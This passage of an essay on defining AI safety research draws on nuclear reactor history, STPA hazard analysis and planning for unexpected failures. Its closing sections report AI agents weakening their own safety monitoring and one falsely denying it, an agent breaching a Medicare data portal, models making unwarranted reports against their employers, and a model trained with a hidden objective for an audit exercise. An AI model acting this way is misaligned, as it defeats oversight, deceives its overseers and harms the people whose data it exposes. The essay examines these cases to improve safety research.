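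A restriction can also act as gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only the team that connects its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want both kinds of research in the same journals and conferences, and want funders to support work that isn't presented as preventing catastrophe. They respond to the worry that research on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would keep its priority if it earned it, though they suspect it would not.

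This argument assumes that the first community always picks the best projects, so that community wins almost by definition. Real funders have to guess which projects are best. They may find it easier to judge a trial of hacking skills than a ten-year study of institutions, so a broad definition would make work on diffuse failures eligible for funding but not likely to get it. Limits can also help researchers get good at something. For example, the narrow rules for attacks on image classifiers let researchers show that many proposed defences did not work.

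Broadening the definition of AI safety beyond catastrophes would not necessarily shift work from narrow scenarios to diffuse failures. Gradual disempowerment is a diffuse failure, but it would be a catastrophe, so the catastrophic definition already includes it. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women is an ordinary harm outside that definition, but it is easy to describe and test. Defining AI safety as engineering is a bigger obstacle to work on gradual disempowerment, because much of that work belongs to economics and political science.

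Some evidence also suggests that the field was already fairly broad. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh describes a review that she and Balint Gyevnar did of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly discussed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. These findings make it hard to argue that talk of extinction had come to dominate published research. But the review excludes forum posts such as Christiano's and unpublished work at AI companies, and it ends before most of these companies had safety frameworks.

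Kasirzadeh warns that a focus on extinction does harm when it crowds out other approaches, but she also wants laws to target "specific, observable failure modes". Defenders of narrow scenarios value a similar specificity. An engineer can check whether a car's emergency brake is on, and a regulator can ban switching it off, but "competitive pressure" gives them nothing so definite to check or ban. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

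That concession is a reason to expect only modest progress from research soon, but not a good reason to do none. Early work on a poorly understood problem often involves finding out which parts are measurable. Researchers then risk forgetting the other parts, so a study of chatbot conversations should state which parts of the larger account it cannot test.

### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

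Critics have often said that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid scenarios of superintelligence are very easy to talk about but are not necessarily the greatest risk. The distraction claim depends on several assumptions, however, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates some of them. One version assumes that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that these draw attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction.

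Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

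Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

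| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes were increases. The exception was a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Only the first increase was significant after adjustment. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements, not substitutes* cites the finding as evidence that concern about one AI risk usually goes along with concern about others.

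The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people dismiss present harms, but they don't compare narrow descriptions with diffuse ones. Misinformation and job losses, two of the immediate harms in the study, can build up slowly from many sources, while an existential threat can be sudden or gradual. Kasirzadeh argues that today's harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. If so, it would make sense to worry more about both.

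### Why researchers' time is different

People can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. Someone who rates their worry about extinction at 6 out of 10 and about misinformation at 8 can raise the first to 7 and leave the second alone. But if a researcher who works 40 hours a week moves ten hours to work on extinction risk, she has ten fewer for everything else, unless one project serves both purposes.

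But public concern can also bring in newcomers and new money, so work on every AI risk might grow even as some people change topics. Hoes and Gilardi can't show which effect is larger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people think about AI, takes their result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

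Institutions may also respond to descriptions differently from individuals. A grant committee has to choose between proposals, defend its choices and show results, which favours threats that are easy to see and count. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments prioritise visible crises over less visible structural risks, and that this habit could itself take control away from people. The argument is plausible, but it concerns an imagined future around 2049, and Sahoo does not measure what funders do today.

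Hoes and Gilardi's design could be adapted to test whether the wording of a threat changes which research gets done. AI safety researchers could read either a narrow or a diffuse account of the same danger and then divide 100 hours of work among several topics, instead of rating their concern. Grant-makers could do the same with a fixed sum of money. Hypothetical choices don't commit participants to anything, so the experimenters would also need to check a year later what the participants had worked on or funded.

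## Can scenarios be written so that they leave room for the unexpected?

Nuclear engineers faced this question decades before AI researchers did. US regulators once judged reactors largely by whether they could survive a short list of specified accidents. In 1979, a reactor melted down in a way that planning for those accidents had not prepared anyone for. Engineers have since developed several ways to look for harm without starting from a single scenario, and researchers have begun to apply some of them to AI.

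### The accident that reactors were built for

A *design-basis accident* is an accident that a nuclear plant's designers must show the plant can withstand. The best-known example was a sudden, complete break in one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water to the reactor. The emergency cooling system would then have to replace the water before the fuel melted. Small-scale tests in 1971 raised doubts about whether the system could do this, which led to 135 days of public hearings and a large increase in research.

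Safety reports had to analyse some 47 events that could start an accident. Loss of coolant was one, but it received "the major attention" in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) research, according to Bennett, Tong and Murley in *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*. They gave the hearings and the severity of such an accident as the main reasons. Research on how people operate the equipment was part of a newer programme.

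On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water slowly escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators and industry had developed a "preoccupation" with large breaks and thought they need not analyse lesser accidents if they could control those. Only automatic equipment can respond fast enough to a large break, but a small one develops slowly, so its outcome depends much more on the operators. One NRC director told the commission that his colleagues had seen the operator as "a force for good", who could only improve matters.

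The President's Commission agreed that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. Companies applying for a licence only had to analyse accidents with a single failure, and this one involved several.

In one respect, the small break was worse than the large break considered during licensing. The plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to reach significant levels after a large break. The President's Commission reports that the small break produced enough within ten hours to burn or explode, raising the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch. As with the UK's influenza plans, preparing for the most severe scenario did not cover everything needed for a milder one.

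### Did large breaks crowd out small ones?

The kinds of failure seen at Three Mile Island had been described before the accident but given low priority. The Reactor Safety Study, a government project that estimated the chances of many accidents, had found that small breaks and *transients* (disturbances such as a loss of pumping power) contributed a large part of the risk. In *Comments on the NRC Safety Research Program Budget* (1979), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC, complained that few research requests reflected this finding. The committee had asked for more work on transients in 1977 and 1978. *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations written by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing.

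The committee also blamed the focus on design-basis accidents and single failures, so that focus appears to have steered research. It is harder to show that research on large breaks crowded out research on small ones. The hearings on large breaks had brought new money into a field from which the NRC's predecessor had taken money to pay for a different type of reactor. Without the hearings, research on small breaks might have received no more than it did.

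One NRC rule could have crowded out research. For about two years before the accident, it generally required a research project to have a request or endorsement from an office that would use the results, such as the reactor licensing office. In *Research Request Requirements* (1979), the committee said the rule may have prevented some exploratory research, but it did not name or count any lost projects.

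After the accident, the NRC's research office asked for an extra $29.8 million for 1980, and the committee supported new money partly because taking the full amount from existing programmes would have disrupted them. For 1981 the office requested about $110 million for loss-of-coolant research, which by then included small breaks, and $12.6 million for risk assessment. Internal reviewers cut the risk assessment request to $7.3 million because the programme was outgrowing the supply of qualified people, a shortage that biodefence also faced.

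The accident also revived interest in *probabilistic risk assessment*, the method behind the Reactor Safety Study. Analysts trace many sequences of failures and estimate how often each would damage the reactor. Suppose a large break happens once in 100,000 years of operation and damages the core half the time, while a small break happens once in 1,000 years and damages it 2% of the time:

> large break: 1/100,000 × 0.5 = 1 in 200,000 per year
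>
> small break: 1/1,000 × 0.02 = 1 in 50,000 per year

The small break is less dangerous when it happens but contributes four times as much risk. Analysts can still miss a sequence nobody has thought of, but the method does not give a scenario more weight for being dramatic.

Some of the earlier work proved useful for other accidents. Engineers had built a test reactor in Idaho to study large breaks, and the research office asked for only $1 million to modify it so that small-break tests could start sooner. The reactor ran about 50 experiments before it closed, and in the last, in 1985, researchers deliberately melted fuel, according to the NRC's 1986 review of its research. The review also describes a drawback of planning for the worst case. Plants had installed massive restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping, but the restraints made the pipes harder to inspect and may have reduced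 safety overall. Later tests showed that a cracked pipe would develop a noticeable leak long before it broke.

*Nuclear reactor safety research since Three Mile Island* describes how research also shifted towards human reliability. But a few years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that a shortage of funds had forced the NRC to suspend, dilute or delay some of its research on human factors.

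### Loosening one slot at a time

The committee wanted the NRC's new research to cover many combinations of mistakes and failures. It thought this research should probably not lead to more design-basis accidents. Someone writing an AI threat scenario can start modestly by changing one detail at a time. In the earlier example, a moderately skilled criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware, shuts down a regional hospital and causes losses above $10 million, all within a year. Each row below loosens one slot in that scenario and leaves the other five unchanged.

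| Slot | Looser wording | What it adds | What becomes harder to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any person, or an AI agent working alone | Spies, hospital staff, and agents that do damage while carrying out another task | One group of recruits no longer represents every attacker |
| Means | Disables the hospital's software in any way | Deleted records and sabotaged updates | Testers can't set everyone the same task |
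| Target | Any service that patients rely on | Pharmacies, laboratories and ambulance dispatch | One mock network is no longer enough |
| Size of harm | Any loss | Many small attacks | It is unclear which results are serious |
| Time span | Within ten years | Gangs that improve slowly | Results may come too late to affect a release |
| Role of AI | AI contributes in some way | Weak points in code that an older model wrote | Comparing gangs with and without the new model misses this |

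The first three changes are fairly easy, because a researcher can add a second group of recruits or another mock network. The last two need a different kind of study. Changing even a single slot can matter a lot. If analysts had asked about smaller breaks before the Three Mile Island accident, their scenarios would have been much closer to what happened.

Chin's dimensions of risk can help a writer check whether a new wording is really different. If the new wording makes the harm accidental, for instance, checking customers' identities becomes less useful and investigating the causes of past failures becomes more useful.

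Loosening every slot leaves something like "AI contributes to patients going without treatment". This covers the slow build-up of flaws in AI-written code, but it is much harder to test. Suppose a region normally has 20 serious hospital outages a year, and such code adds four. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about √20, or 4.5, so one bad year means little. Over n years there are 4n extra outages, and chance moves the total by about √(20n). The extra outages are twice as large as the chance variation when:

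> 4n = 2√(20n), so n = 5 years

Even if the researcher knew the normal rate exactly, she would need about five years to see the effect, and longer to show that AI caused it.

### Starting from the loss

That last wording resembles the starting point of *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, asks how each control action could become unsafe, and works out why that might happen.

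In the hospital case, the loss is that patients go without treatment, and one control action is installing a software update. Staff could fail to install an update they need, install a faulty one, install one too late, or stop an installation too soon. The analyst then looks for causes. Perhaps an AI reviewer approved a faulty update because it passed every test, but the model that wrote the code had also written the tests. This failure involves no attacker. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

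The best evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA analysis, and Google concluded, with hindsight, that doing it earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius found that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way to identify hazards. SaferAI later similarly found no process for discovering new risks.

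*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One of the related methods treats published safety frameworks as an early design for a control system, and it revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents identify someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can restrict it. Tests of a model's abilities would not reveal such a gap. However, the company's staff may know who has that power, so these are gaps in the public record and not necessarily in practice.

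Analysts can also use STPA on their own tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to AI-assisted hazard analysis and identified dangers such as a tool emailing a report before anyone has fixed its errors.

STPA depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists of hazards. Someone also has to decide which losses count and where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the company and defined losses from its point of view. An AI company that did the same would look closely at its own code but might never consider the hospitals running code that its customers wrote with its models.

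### Planning for capabilities

Another approach, *capability-based planning*, is to work out what defenders must be able to do, whatever the cause of the trouble. The "capabilities" here are the defenders' own, unlike those in a capability threshold. The US Defense Department adopted a version in 2001, planning more around how an enemy might fight than around who the enemy would be. Planning for pathogen families and routes of transmission follows similar reasoning.

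Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control suits this approach. They say an AI company has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. A company could practise all four, for instance by having an agent make harmless changes to a copy of its code and timing how long staff take to find and undo them. They also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough for fast-moving agents. If an agent makes four changes a minute, staff would have 120 to check by the time they received a warning.

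The drill works equally well whether a spy, a careless employee or the model itself caused the changes. But it can't show how fast is fast enough. That depends on how quickly harm could spread, which the company needs scenarios to estimate. Being ready for everything is also expensive, and a company that improves every capability a little may not be good enough at any of them.

### Searching without a script

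In open-ended *red teaming*, testers probe a system for weaknesses without a list of failures to look for. Anthropic tested a version of this in March 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data. This is good evidence that people can find a failure nobody has described to them, although the flaw was planted and the teams knew they were looking for something.

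AI can now do much of the searching for unexpected behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through conversations with invented users and tools, while another model scores the results. Its audits revealed that some models tried to report their employers for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Few people would have listed that as a threat. People still write the instructions that start each audit and choose what to score, so an automated search can miss what they overlook.

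An audit that finds no bad behaviour doesn't rule it out. If an auditor sees none in 3,000 independent conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that has a million conversations a day could still misbehave in up to 1,000 of them, and real users may do things the auditor never tried.

### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including one about an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". These were the first reports under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company also introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*)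 and promised to track such behaviour more closely (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more closely*).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Information Age reported that an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

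On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

OpenAI already listed "undermining safeguards" as one of its Research Categories, though without a threshold, so these failures were not completely unknown. The company's cybersecurity threshold describes what a model can do, whereas the October cases showed what agents did with ordinary instructions. Researchers can now test for this behavior by giving agents routine tasks with ambiguous instructions and counting how often the agents interfere with monitoring. Incident reports can supply new narrow scenarios in this way.

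A report only helps if it reaches someone who can use it. About 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, another plant with the same kind of reactor had a similar accident while running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer drafted a warning for operators, but they never received it. AI companies also decide what to publish, and readers can learn little from 19 cases about how often agents misbehave unless they know how many tasks the agents carried out. Slow harm may not look like an incident. Ten years of hospital outages could appear as hundreds of unrelated software faults unless somebody collects the reports and looks for a common cause.

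### Setting money aside

All these methods need staff and money, which are harder to get for a search for unnamed failures than for work on a named threat. The fault-tree experiments showed that people give too little weight to causes missing from a list. A funder could therefore reserve a fixed share of its budget for the catch-all category, so that nobody has to argue for it again each year. With a $50 million budget and a 10% reserve, it would have $5 million for projects that don't have to name a threat.

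No AI funder seems to have published a test of this idea, but the NRC's history includes something close to one. In 1977, Congress told the agency to plan research on making reactors safer in general. The resulting plan listed five areas, including containment and human interaction. After Three Mile Island, the advisory committee noted that all the safety improvement research proposed in response to the accident fell well within those areas.

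But it had received very little money. The White House budget office cut the request for 1980 from $4.3 million to $1 million, and after the accident the NRC's reviewers left the whole 1981 request of $6.6 million for the commissioners to decide. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards later said that research requested by other NRC offices had sometimes received higher priority than the research it recommended. A fixed share of funding would protect broad work from this competition, if the funder kept to it when money was short.

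The reserve could still end up funding familiar subjects if reviewers favour measurable threats or applicants relabel their existing work. The right share is also a guess. The committee's proposal for studying a broad range of severe accidents, including sequences that researchers had overlooked, needed only about ten person-years, so a useful search can be small. A funder could check after five years how many threats the reserve had added to its main list. If it had added none, the list might already have been good, or the reviewers might have chosen the wrong projects.
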